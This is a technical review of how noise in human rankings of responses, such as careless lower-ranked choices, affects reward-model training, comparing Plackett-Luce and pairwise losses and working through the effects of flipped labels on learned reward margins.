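When the scale λ_k is 1, the choice follows the ordinary model. When it is between 0 and 1, differences in reward affect the choice less, and at 0 the person picks at random. Doubling every reward and halving every scale would leave the probabilities unchanged, so researchers fix λ₁ at 1 and measure the other scales relative to it.

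Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a labeler makes the first choice with λ = 1 and the second with λ = 0.3. A comes first with probability 66.5%, B with 24.5% and C with 9.0%. If A comes first, the labeler then chooses between B and C. Their margin of 1 is scaled down to 0.3, so C wins 42.6% of the time, compared with 26.9% at λ = 1. C ranks above B if C comes first, or if A comes first and C second, which gives a total probability of 0.090 + 0.665 × 0.426 = 37.3%. B ranks above A if B comes first, or if C comes first and B second, which gives 0.245 + 0.090 × 0.426 = 28.3%.

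| Pair | Margin | Reversed if λ₂ = 1 | Reversed if λ₂ = 0.3 | Reversed if λ₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (top pair) | 1 | 26.9% | 28.3% | 29.0% |
| A and C | 2 | 11.9% | 17.7% | 21.2% |
| B and C (bottom pair) | 1 | 26.9% | 37.3% | 42.3% |

Noise in the second choice hardly affects the top pair, because the first choice nearly always determines that pair's order. The order of the bottom pair, B and C, usually depends on the second choice. Even if the labeler makes that choice at random, the error rate for B and C stays below 50%, because the labeler's first choice is B more often than C.

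The table groups errors by the true order of the responses, but a real project has only the recorded order. In this example, the responses recorded in the last two places are the wrong way round 23.2% of the time when λ₂ is 1 and 40.8% when it is 0.3.

### People who can rank only their top few

One scale per position treats all labelers alike, although some may rank a whole list carefully while others give up after the first item. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, divide people into hidden classes instead. Someone in class j ranks their top j items according to the Plackett-Luce model and puts the others in random order. If p_j is the share of people in class j, the probability of a ranking is

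$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} p_j \, \frac{1}{(K-j)!} \prod_{k=1}^{j} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

where 1/(K−j)! is the chance of any particular order of the remaining items. Nobody has to say which class they belong to. The researchers estimate the shares and the rewards together, from the rankings alone.

The model is meant to avoid two problems: using everyone's full ranking biases the estimates if some people can't do the task, while using only first choices discards useful information from those who can. Van Dijk, Fok and Paap (2007), in a working paper with the same title, report that when some people could rank, the model gave more precise estimates than first choices alone, without the bias from using everyone's full ranking.

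If a labeler correctly picks the best of nine responses but orders the other eight at random, 28 of the 36 pairwise comparisons are random, and on average 14 of those are wrong.

The most detailed estimates come from *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity* (Castelein, Fok and Paap, 2020). It uses a Dutch survey in which 2,261 people ranked 16 political goals, such as fighting crime and protecting freedom of speech, with the starting order shuffled for each person. When the researchers fitted a separate scale for each choice, λ fell almost steadily down the list. (They report its inverse, which rose from 1.00 to 4.54.) The last column of the table below shows how often a person would pick the worse of two goals if only those two were left and their rewards differed by 1.

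| Choice | Estimated λ | Chance of picking the worse goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 26.9% |
| 4th | 0.83 | 30.4% |
| 8th | 0.54 | 36.9% |
| 12th | 0.36 | 41.1% |
| 15th (last) | 0.22 | 44.5% |

The ordinary model, with λ = 1 throughout, gave much smaller margins than the model with separate scales. "Maintain order" scored 2.45 above the baseline goal (taking good care of immigrants) in the ordinary model, compared with 4.04 in the model with separate scales.

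Castelein and colleagues then let people differ, using models in which a person moves between phases while working down the list and each phase has its own scale. The best-fitting version had four phases. Nearly everyone starts by choosing accurately, then may drop to a less accurate phase with a λ of about 0.44, then to random choice, and may finally recover and rank the bottom items accurately. The published probabilities imply that about half of the respondents are still in the accurate phase at the sixth choice. At the last choice, about one in five is choosing accurately (half of them after recovering), three in five are in the less accurate phase, and one in five is choosing at random.

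These shares depend heavily on the model. Castelein and colleagues also fitted a version of Fok and colleagues' classes, in which people choose either accurately or at random. Its probabilities imply that about half of the respondents ranked all 16 goals accurately. But "accurately" meant less in this version, because its estimated margins were smaller. "Maintain order" scored 2.82 above the baseline, compared with 3.98 in the four-phase model. This version seems to have counted some noisy choices as accurate, so its result is weak evidence that half of the rankings can be trusted.

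There is some evidence, though not strong, that people become accurate again at the bottom of a ranking. Adding this recovery to the all-or-nothing model improved the fit on two of three standard criteria, but the third, which penalises extra parameters most heavily, favoured the simpler model. The estimated chances of recovery at particular positions were also very uncertain.

If a model assumes that everyone has the same preferences, someone who carefully ranks an unpopular goal first looks like someone choosing at random. Fok and colleagues estimated that 4% of people couldn't rank even their first item, but Castelein and colleagues, who let preferences vary from person to person, put that share at about zero in the comparable model. A developer who estimates each labeler's reliability from how well their rankings match the average could also mistake unusual preferences for random choices.

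A decline may also have causes other than tiredness. Castelein and colleagues applied a similar model to people making 18 choices between two meals and found that more were still learning the task at the start than were tired by the end.

### How consistent rankers can look unreliable

Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, showed that the coefficients can shrink even when nobody makes a mistake. They assume that each person gives every option a value and ranks the options by it. The value has a systematic part, which the researcher wants to estimate, and a random part, which the researcher can't see. If the random parts follow the skewed type I extreme value distribution, the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly. Other distributions can produce rankings that look noisier further down.

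The clearest example has three options. The systematic values are 2.221, 1.111 and 0, and the random parts follow a uniform distribution, in which every value within a fixed range is equally likely. Out of every 96 people, 64 put option 1 first, 25 put option 2 first and 7 put option 3 first. Fitting the model to these first choices alone gives log(64/7) = 2.213 for option 1 and log(25/7) = 1.273 for option 2, with option 3 fixed at 0.

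According to those estimates, option 2 should beat option 3 for 50 of the 64 people who put option 1 first (78%), but it does so for only 44 (69%). Among people who put option 2 first, option 1 should beat option 3 for 90% but does so for only 80%. The second choices look less reliable than the first, even though everyone ranked the options without error by their own values. Fitting the full rankings lowers the estimates to 1.845 and 0.882.

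This happens because the first choice carries information about the remaining options. If option 1 came first, option 2 did not have the highest value, which rules out many of the cases in which it would have beaten option 3 easily. The odds between the remaining options depend on which option came first if the random parts are uniform, but not if they follow the extreme value distribution.

In this example, the full rankings contain as many errors at the top as at the bottom. Option 1 beats option 2 in 69 of the 96 rankings, and option 2 beats option 3 in 69 as well. The two pairs have the same margin and the same reversal rate, but in the earlier example with λ₂ = 0.3, two pairs with equal margins had reversal rates of 28.3% and 37.3%.

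The estimates from first choices are also inaccurate. They put the margin between options 2 and 3 at 1.273, when the true margin is 1.111 and full rankings give 0.882. Full rankings predict first choices less accurately, though, putting option 3's chance of coming first at 10.3% when the true figure is 7.3%.

Yan and Yoo also simulated 10,000 samples for each setting to check how often researchers would be misled. A standard test for inconsistent ranking should give a false alarm in 5% of samples. With uniform random parts, it gave one in 22% of samples of 100 people and 79% of samples of 500. In the larger samples, the estimated λ for the second choice averaged 0.65, as though people had become careless after picking their favourite. When the random parts did follow the extreme value distribution, the false alarm rate was about 5% and λ stayed close to 1.

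In simulations with five options, normally distributed random parts and samples of 500, the estimates of λ averaged 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63 for the second, third and fourth choices. The estimates in the Dutch survey declined steadily in much the same way. They fell further, to 0.22, but the Dutch list had 16 items, and the simulated estimates were still falling when the simulated lists ended. The size of the decline therefore doesn't prove that the Dutch respondents became less careful.

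This is a serious objection to using attenuation as a measure of label noise. It means that shrinking coefficients are weak evidence that people rank their lower choices badly, though they may still do so. If labelers choose carelessly near the bottom, a developer might reasonably give lower ranks less weight in training, but this would discard good judgements if the assumed distribution is wrong instead.

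### Telling the two explanations apart

In *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, Nair, Bhat and colleagues used a rank-ordered probit, which assumes that the random parts are normally distributed and takes earlier choices into account when calculating the probability of later ones. They generated rankings of eight options with four kinds of random part and fitted probit and logit models using one to seven ranks. As they added ranks, the probit coefficients shrank much less than the logit ones when the random parts were normal, uniform or logistic. With extreme value random parts, which suit the logit, the probit coefficients grew.

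One test is to add separate scales to the probit model and check whether they still decrease down the list. If they do, carelessness or uncertainty is a more plausible explanation than it would be from a logit model alone. Nair and colleagues tried this on two real datasets and got a different result on each.

Ninety-one Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. In the logit model, λ fell significantly at several ranks, though only at the loose 10% level. In the probit model, there was no significant fall. Nair and colleagues take this difference as very strong evidence that the fall in the logit model came from assuming the wrong distribution. That seems too confident, because the probit scale estimates also fell, and with only 91 students, a moderate real decline could easily have gone undetected.

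The other dataset had 903 observations from a survey of Hong Kong minibus operators, who ranked four hypothetical vehicles that differed in features such as fuel type and price. The scales fell significantly at lower ranks even in the probit model, but by much less than in the logit model. This is probably the best evidence that reliability really does fall somewhat at lower ranks and that the usual logit model exaggerates the drop. It isn't conclusive, because the probit model's assumption of normally distributed errors may also be wrong.

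An experiment could avoid most of these assumptions by placing the same two responses, whose order is fairly clear, in different parts of a list. Some labelers would rank them with a better third response, so that the pair usually falls at the bottom, and others would rank them with a worse one, so that it usually falls at the top. If labelers sort by value and the random parts are independent, the third response can't change how often they reverse the pair, whatever the distribution. If labelers are less careful with later choices, they will reverse the pair more often when it is at the bottom.

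With the rewards and scales in the example above, the expected reversal rates in the experiment would be 28.3% and 37.3%. About 420 lists of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. The third response might confound the comparison by changing how people see the other two, for example by drawing attention to a factual error that both contain. Using several third responses would make such an effect less likely to determine the result.

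Asking the same people to rank the same list again would also help. In Yan and Yoo's account, the random part may be a stable personal taste that the researcher hasn't measured, in which case people would repeat their rankings exactly. People who had ordered the lower items at random would repeat the top of the list but change the bottom. The second ranking would have to come long enough after the first for people to have forgotten their answers.

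### Whether the pattern holds for chatbot responses

People ranking political goals or vehicle specifications in surveys can read each item in seconds and are reporting their own preferences, whereas labelers ranking chatbot responses have to judge long texts against instructions. Labelers may also find bad responses unusually easy to recognise, which would make the bottom of their rankings more reliable than the bottom of the survey rankings.

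Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, collected responses from 31 language models to 90 questions about Korean culture and society, and had two people from a group of 15 score each response from 1 to 5. The two gave the same score 52% of the time, differed by one point 31% of the time, and differed by more 17% of the time. Agreement was highest for the lowest score and fell steadily towards the highest, even though the annotators had a reference answer showing what a 5 should look like.

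This finding is the opposite of the survey results, but it does not directly contradict them, because the annotators scored responses one at a time instead of ranking a list. Annotators are also more likely to agree by chance on common scores, so some of the higher agreement at the bottom could come from weak models producing many bad responses.

Many of those responses also had obvious faults. In a sample of about 375, Son and colleagues found 149 with stray non-Korean text and 105 that seemed incomplete, for instance because the model refused to answer. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and some were very small. Stronger models probably produce fewer such failures. If a developer samples all the responses from one strong model, labelers may see only decent responses and have no easy choices for the bottom places.

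The middle of the list may be the hardest part to rank even for a labeler who takes equal care throughout. Suppose nine responses have rewards drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the best two are 1.1 apart, as are the worst two, but the fifth is only 0.55 from each neighbour. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labelers reverse a pair that is 1.1 apart about 25% of the time and a pair that is 0.55 apart about 37%. The extra reversals come from near-ties, which the model already allows for.

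Where errors fall also depends on the order in which labelers fill the list. The stage-scale model assumes that they start with the best response and work down. A labeler who picks the best and worst first makes the last and perhaps least careful choices in the middle. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers scored every response before ranking any of them, so they may not have followed a fixed sequence. A researcher who fits falling scales to such lists could attribute errors to the bottom ranks that labelers made elsewhere. Researchers could easily check the model's assumption by recording the order in which labelers place responses.

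None of the studies discussed here reports how often labelers agree at each position in a ranking of chatbot responses, though such figures may exist elsewhere. The roughly 75% agreement between InstructGPT's labelers is an average over all comparisons. Projects that collect several rankings of the same responses could calculate agreement by position from their raw data. OpenAssistant, for example, asked for three rankings of each set of replies before merging them. For any set with at least three replies, one could take the top two and the bottom two in one person's ranking and check how often the other two people put each pair in the same order. This would also require a separate estimate of how much the replies differ in quality, because nearly equal replies and careless labeling both lower agreement.

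## How a noisy ranking enters the training loss

A ranking error reaches the reward model through the training loss, whether it comes from carelessness, a hard judgement or a misclick. Under rank breaking, one misplaced response can produce several wrong labels. Moving a response m places up or down reverses m pairs, one for each response it passes. Exchanging two responses d places apart reverses 2d − 1 pairs, because each of the d − 1 responses between them changes order with both, and the two change order with each other.

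If a labeler swaps the first and last of nine responses, d is 8 and 15 of the 36 labels are wrong, nearly as many as the average of 18 for a random order. A labeler who misunderstands the task and ranks from worst to best gets all 36 wrong. When labelers compare each pair separately, one misclick makes only one label wrong.

### Why 36 pairs are worth about eleven

The wrong labels from one mistake are also correlated. If a labeler misses a false claim and ranks the worst response first, all eight of its pairs are wrong, and it has no correct comparisons to offset them. If errors were independent, a response that wrongly won one comparison would probably lose most of the others, which would limit the damage.

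The labels are correlated even when the labeler makes no mistakes. A ranking of nine items produces 36 pairwise labels, and the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. Of the about 69 billion ways to label 36 pairs, only about one in 189,000 is consistent with a ranking.

A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose nine responses are equally good, so their order is random. The number of pairs that a given response wins is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, which has a variance of 6.67. If labelers judged the same eight pairs separately, the variance would be 2. Wins in a ranking are therefore 3.33 times as variable, and the 36 labels measure the rewards only as precisely as 36/3.33 = 10.8 independent comparisons. For K responses of nearly equal quality, the number of independent comparisons that one broken ranking is worth is

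$$N_K = \frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$$

A ranked list of four items gives six pairwise labels, which together carry as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons. A developer who treats the 36 labels from a list of nine as independent will report margins of error that are too small by a factor of about 1.8.

### Why OpenAI kept each prompt's pairs together

Ouyang and colleagues kept each prompt's pairs together because of this correlation. When the pairs were shuffled, a single pass through the data made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted its training labels at the expense of predicting new ones. The model already tended to overfit after seeing the data once, and a pass through shuffled pairs could use each response in a list of nine in eight separate updates, which was much like showing the model that response eight times.

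If y₁ is the response ranked first and y_K the one ranked last, their loss for all the pairs from one prompt is

$$L(x) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big)$$

The network scores each response once, compares all the scores and makes one update. This considerably improved accuracy on held-out comparisons and saved computation.

The derivative of this loss helps explain why. For the response in place i it is

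$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x,y_i)} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \Big( \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big) - (K-i) \Big)$$

The sum is the number of pairs the current rewards predict the response will win, and K − i is the number it won. Training raises the reward of a response that won more pairs than predicted and lowers the reward of one that won fewer. A response in fifth place out of nine won four pairs and lost four, so its upward and downward pushes largely cancel within the update. If the pairs were shuffled, the network would receive those eight pushes at different times and could memorise something about the response from each.

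Averaging over the pairs also gives every prompt the same weight. If the loss were a plain sum, a list of nine responses, including any mistakes in it, would count six times as much as a list of four. But batching doesn't correct any labels, so if the labeler swapped the first and last of nine responses, 15 of the 36 terms in the average are still wrong.

### Errors at the top and errors at the bottom

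The alternative to rank breaking is to train on the whole ranking at once, using the negative logarithm of its Plackett-Luce probability as the loss. The two losses respond differently to the same mistake. Suppose the reward model already assigns the correct rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 to four responses, A, B, C and D. The table shows how strongly one bad ranking pushes the reward of the misplaced response, before any averaging over pairs.

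| Mistake | Push from broken pairs | Push from Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|
| D, the worst, ranked first | up 2.56 | up 0.97 |
| A, the best, ranked last | down 2.56 | down 2.44 |

The two losses have different scales, so their values are best compared within each column. The broken-pairs loss is the same for both mistakes, since each reverses three pairs. The Plackett-Luce loss rises far more when the good response, A, is ranked last than when D is ranked first. Ranking D first counts as one unlikely choice, after which D leaves the list and the remaining choices are in the expected order. When A comes last, the labeler has passed over it three times, and each of those choices counts as evidence against A.

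Under Plackett-Luce, one ranking of K responses can push a reward up by at most 1, but it can push a reward down by as much as K − 1, which is 8 for a list of nine. If the ranking is broken into pairs instead, the limit is K − 1 in both directions. Under Plackett-Luce, a labeler therefore does much more harm by forgetting about a good response until the end than by overlooking a fault and ranking a bad response too high.

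Plackett-Luce has a practical advantage if labelers choose the top few responses carefully and rush the rest. The rushed choices are separate factors at the end of the formula, so a developer can delete them. If the ranking is broken into pairs instead, the equivalent is to delete every pair in which both responses rank below a cutoff.

### Which pairs a developer can leave out

Deleting the pairs below a cutoff introduces no bias if the Plackett-Luce model holds, because the odds between two responses then do not depend on which other responses are available. The remaining pairs therefore still have the right win rates. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024), a paper on choosing which products to offer, proves a version of this for people who pick one item from a set. As the number of picks of either i or j grows, the share that go to i approaches the Bradley-Terry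 probability. After 1,000 such picks, the chance that the share is at least five percentage points too high is below 1%.

Other ways of thinning the pairs introduce bias even when labelers are perfectly careful. One is to keep only neighbouring pairs, on the grounds that the labeler probably compared those directly. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The win rates among neighbours then imply a margin of 0.83 between A and B instead of 1, and 1.42 between A and C instead of 2. The margin between A and C shrinks because they are neighbours only when B comes first or last, which happens disproportionately in rankings where C did unusually well or A unusually badly.

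Asking only for the best and worst of four responses has the opposite effect. The missing pair is always the middle two, and the order of two given responses is less predictable when they fill those places than when they don't. With the four rewards used above, B beats C in 73% of full rankings but in 76% of those where best-worst answers reveal their order, which implies a margin of 1.17 instead of 1. To fit best-worst data accurately, a developer should therefore use a formula for best-worst choices, not the ordinary loss on the five known pairs.

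### What the theorems say about longer lists

The standard comparison of the two losses is *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). It assumes that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, the reward estimated with either loss converges to the correct one as data accumulates. The full likelihood has lower variance in large samples because it uses the exact probability of each ranking, while splitting rankings into pairs treats correlated comparisons as independent.

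The full likelihood is modestly more precise than broken pairs. For responses of nearly equal quality, a list of nine provides as much information as 12.3 independent comparisons under the full likelihood and 10.8 under broken pairs. Broken pairs would therefore need about 14% more lists for the same precision, or 6% more with lists of four. In simulations with up to 500 rankings, Zhu and colleagues also found smaller errors with the full likelihood, and the difference was larger for lists of nine than for lists of four. They generated the rankings from the Plackett-Luce model, so the simulations do not show what happens when people's rankings depart from it.

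Their guarantees for limited data look less favourable to the full likelihood, because its error bound grows with the square of the list length, K, while the bound for rankings split into pairs has no such factor. They think this difference probably comes from a loose proof. They also treat K as a small constant because people can compare only a few items, and they cite advice to use no more than seven, though InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine.

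Work on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses what to ask about, distinguishes the benefit of comparing more items at once from the benefit of ranking more of them. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) shows that when people report only the winner, larger sets cannot speed up learning compared with pairs. This fits the equal-quality case, where picking the best of K responses is worth 2(1 − 1/K) independent comparisons, always less than two. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) shows that ranking the top m items makes learning m times as efficient. The algorithm in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) achieves a similar gain by breaking each ranking into pairs, since a top-m ranking supplies about m times as many pairs as a winner alone.

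For reinforcement learning from preferences, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, observe that earlier guarantees failed to improve with longer lists and sometimes got worse. Their own method offers the labeler the options whose rewards are most uncertain on average. With d features and T lists of K options each, they prove that the shortfall of the learned behaviour from the best possible is at most of order

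$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{TK}}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Replacing pairs with the same number of lists of nine divides this bound by √4.5, or about 2.1. They also prove that no method can do better than order d/(K√T), which leaves room for a larger gain from long lists than their method guarantees.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports that Lee and colleagues nevertheless found that breaking the same rankings into pairs ran faster and gave better results than the Plackett-Luce loss. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' theorem, which concerns large samples that follow the model exactly. The Plackett-Luce loss's advantage of 6% to 14% could easily disappear when the sample is small or departs from the model.

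Katkuri and colleagues also describe a result by Xu and Kankanhalli that favours Plackett-Luce over Bradley-Terry. When preferences are nearly certain, a tiny change in one comparison can greatly change either model's prediction for another, but Plackett-Luce is provably less sensitive. For example, if A and C each beat B 99.9% of the time, Bradley-Terry gives A a 50% chance of beating C. If A's recorded rate against B drops to 99%, that chance falls to 9%. Fewer than one extra labeling error per hundred comparisons of an easy pair can therefore distort the prediction for a pair that labelers may never have compared.

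### How much extra noise would cancel the gain

These guarantees for longer lists all assume that the same Plackett-Luce model describes the labeler at any list length. They allow for near-ties but not for a labeler who becomes careless at, say, the seventh response, so they don't show whether long lists are worthwhile for real labelers.

A rough calculation shows how much carelessness would cancel the gain. Suppose labelers sometimes give a random order, which adds a flip rate of ε to the reversals the model already expects. This shrinks the average difference in wins between a better and a worse response by a factor of 1 − 2ε. If the responses are nearly equal in quality, the random variation stays about the same, so the developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data for the same precision, which is about 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 10% and four times as much at 25%.

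The benefit of a list depends on what it costs. If reading is the main cost, a list of nine takes as long as 4.5 pairs, and its 10.8 comparisons' worth of information is a gain of 2.4 times. The general formula is 3(K − 1)/(K + 1), which gives 1.8 for a list of four and never reaches 3. Writing ε₂ for the flip rate in separate pairs and ε_K for the rate in lists, the list loses its advantage when

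$$1 - 2\varepsilon_K = (1 - 2\varepsilon_2)\sqrt{\frac{K+1}{3(K-1)}}$$

| Flip rate in separate pairs | Break-even rate, lists of four | Break-even rate, lists of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.7% | 17.7% |
| 5% | 16.5% | 21.0% |
| 10% | 20.2% | 24.2% |
| 20% | 27.6% | 30.6% |

If labelers flip 10% of separate pairs, lists of nine are a better use of reading time as long as their flip rate stays below 24%. Moving from lists of four to lists of nine is harder to justify. If lists of four have a flip rate of 10%, lists of nine lose their advantage once their flip rate reaches 15.4%.

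Both comparisons assume that reading takes up nearly all of the labeler's time. If most of the effort goes into comparing, separate pairs would be better even if long lists added no noise, because sorting nine responses can take 19 comparisons and the resulting list is worth only 10.8. The figures would also change if the responses differed widely in quality, or if labelers made their errors mainly at the bottom of the list instead of throughout.

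### Experiments with simulated robots

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested lists against separate pairs, using the same number of comparisons for each. Their method, LiRE, builds a list by inserting one clip of robot behaviour at a time. It compares the new clip with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and repeats this until it finds the new clip's place. Clips of similar quality can tie. LiRE then breaks the list into pairs, which gave about 11 training pairs per comparison.

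With 500 comparisons by a simulated judge, lists raised the average success rate on eight robot-arm tasks from 54% to 75%. Those results used a variant of the Bradley-Terry formula that replaces the exponentials of the rewards with the rewards themselves. With the usual formula, lists raised the average only from 40% to 46%, but from 57% to 75% after much longer training. The simulated judge made no errors, so nearly every label inferred from a list was correct. This is why lists could do better here even though the comparisons were the main cost, contrary to the calculation above.

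Choi and colleagues then reversed each of the judge's answers with a probability of up to 30%. Performance fell less with lists than with separate pairs. On the lever-pulling task, lists with 30% of answers reversed did better than separate pairs with none reversed.

LiRE's method of building lists probably explains some of this. Placing an eighth clip into a correctly ordered list of seven takes three comparisons. A single error leaves the clip an average of 2.5 places from its true position if it occurs in the first comparison, 1.5 places if in the second, and one place if in the third. Later answers therefore limit the effect of earlier mistakes, as long as errors are independent. They would not help someone who had misread the clip, since that person would misjudge it every time. The experiment also kept the error rate constant as the list grew, so it did not test whether longer lists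 make people less accurate. In a small trial with real judgements, one of the researchers made 200 comparisons for each method, and lists raised the success rate on a single task from 43% to 91%.

Choi and colleagues also tried a listwise loss, which averaged 67% on the eight tasks with 500 comparisons, against 75% when the rankings were broken into pairs. This is weak evidence about Plackett-Luce, because their loss was not the full likelihood. It gave the clips evenly spaced target scores according to rank and used only each clip's chance of coming first.

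Katkuri and colleagues compared the two losses directly in August 2026. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that handles images and text, rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how close each was to completing a task. They trained reward models on these rankings with each loss, and another on separate pairs. Each method received four lists or four pairs per round of training. The table gives the average success rates over five runs.

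| Training data and loss | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Lists of 3, broken pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Lists of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Lists of 4, broken pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Lists of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Lists of 5, broken pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Separate pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |

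Only one of the nine comparisons between the two losses was statistically significant, the 26% against 7% on Button Press with lists of five (p = 0.045). After correcting for the nine comparisons, the p-value was 0.405. Katkuri and colleagues suggest that keeping the whole ranking may help with longer lists, but the result could easily be chance. Breaking rankings into pairs gave the higher average in six of the nine comparisons, but this is no stronger evidence in favor of pairs.

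More surprisingly, neither loss did consistently better with four lists of five than with four separate pairs, even though the lists imply 40 pairwise labels per round, ten times as many. Correlation between labels from the same list explains part of this, since a list of five provides only about as much information as five independent comparisons when the images are similar. Noise may explain some of the rest, because the model had to rank every list completely, even when two images looked almost the same. The pairwise method, by contrast, kept a comparison only if the model chose one image over the other.

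Averaged over the three tasks, results with both losses improved when lists grew from three items to four, then worsened at five. This is consistent with rankings becoming less accurate as they grew longer. But the standard errors reached 22 percentage points, and Katkuri and colleagues report only how well the robot performed, not how often the model ranked the images correctly.

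## What wrong labels do to the learned reward and to the system trained on it

With enough data, a reward model trained on pairwise labels reproduces the recorded win rates, including whatever the wrong labels contributed to them. The effect is easiest to calculate for uniform flips at a rate of ε. Let Δ be the true reward margin of A over B. A appears as the winner if the labeler prefers A and the label is right, which has probability (1 − ε)σ(Δ), or if the labeler prefers B and the label is wrong, which has probability ε(1 − σ(Δ)). Adding the two gives

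$$P(A \text{ recorded as winner}) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

and the Bradley-Terry margin that matches this win rate is

$$\hat\Delta = \ln \frac{\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)}{1-\varepsilon - (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)}$$

As long as the error rate ε is below one half, the better response wins more than half of its recorded comparisons, so it still gets the higher reward. The margin between the two responses shrinks, however. Small margins are multiplied by about 1 − 2ε. Large margins shrink proportionally more, because the recorded win rate for any pair is at most 1 − ε, which limits the fitted margin to ln((1 − ε)/ε).

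| Flip rate | True margin 1 | True margin 2 | True margin 3 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.89 | 1.68 | 2.28 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.42 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Attenuation therefore changes the relative sizes of reward margins as well as their scale. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 2, so A is better than C by 3. With 20% of labels flipped, the recorded win rates imply margins of 0.57, 0.99 and 1.22. The first two add up to 1.56, not 1.22, so no set of scores can fit all three pairs exactly. If every pair occurs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit has margins of 0.47, 0.88 and 1.35.

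The same compromise applies to careless rankings. Suppose a labeler orders the whole list at random 40% of the time and otherwise follows the Plackett-Luce model. Half of the pairs in the random lists are wrong, so the win rates are exactly those produced by a 20% flip rate. Fitting the rankings with the full Plackett-Luce loss, instead of breaking them into pairs, gives similar margins of about 0.44, 0.95 and 1.39.

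### How noise can reverse an order

Uniform flips preserve the order of two responses that labelers compared directly, but they can reverse the order of two that labelers never compared. Suppose four responses, A, B, C and D, have rewards of 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the data compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. At a flip rate of 20%, A's margin over D shrinks from 6 to 1.38, close to the ceiling. B's margin over C and C's margin over D each shrink from 2 to 0.99, which puts B 1.97 above D. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although A's true reward is higher by 2.

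Uniform flips can't reverse the order of two responses within a ranking split into pairs, because every response is compared with every other and the better of the two still wins more often against each of them. This is a reason to keep all the pairs. A reversal can happen when a reward model has to compare responses that appear only in different sets of comparisons, and the risk is greater when flip rates differ between those sets. If A's true reward is 3 higher than C's in data with 25% flips, and B's is 2 higher than C's in clean data, the fitted margins are 0.98 and 2, and the model wrongly ranks B above A.

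The learned reward can also reverse the order of two directly compared responses if the flip rate for that pair exceeds one half. Instance-dependent noise can cause this even when the average flip rate is low, most obviously when labelers share a bias. Suppose A is better than B by 1, but B has a confident tone that makes labelers overrate it by 1.5. They then choose as though B were better by 0.5, and pick A only 38% of the time. With 11 independent labels, the majority favours A about 20% of the time. With 101 labels it does so less than 1% of the time, so collecting more labels makes a wrong majority more likely.

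In a long list, the starting order can determine whether carelessness shrinks a margin or reverses it. Suppose 60% of labelers leave the middle of the list as they found it, while the other 40% sort it and get a given pair right 85% of the time. If a machine suggested the starting order and got that pair wrong, only 34% of the rankings will have it right, and the reward model will learn the wrong order. If the project instead shuffles the list for each labeler, half of the careless rankings will have the pair right by chance. That raises the total to 64%, so the margin shrinks but isn't reversed.

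Benchmark results suggest that reward models learn some preferences backwards. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 36 reward models on human comparisons, using two datasets, three language models and six loss functions. They tested the models on RM-Bench, whose hard section pairs a good answer in a plain style with a worse answer in a more elaborate style. On that section, 34 of the 36 models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. It is unclear from the scores whether the preference for elaborate answers came from the labelers or was already in the language models, but random label flips alone would have pulled the scores towards 50%, not below it.

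### Memorising wrong labels

The attenuation formula assumes that the reward model learns win rates. Most pairs in a dataset have only one label, so the model can estimate a win rate only by treating similar pairs alike. A network with billions of parameters can instead memorize the label of each training pair, and it then reproduces the wrong labels along with the right ones.

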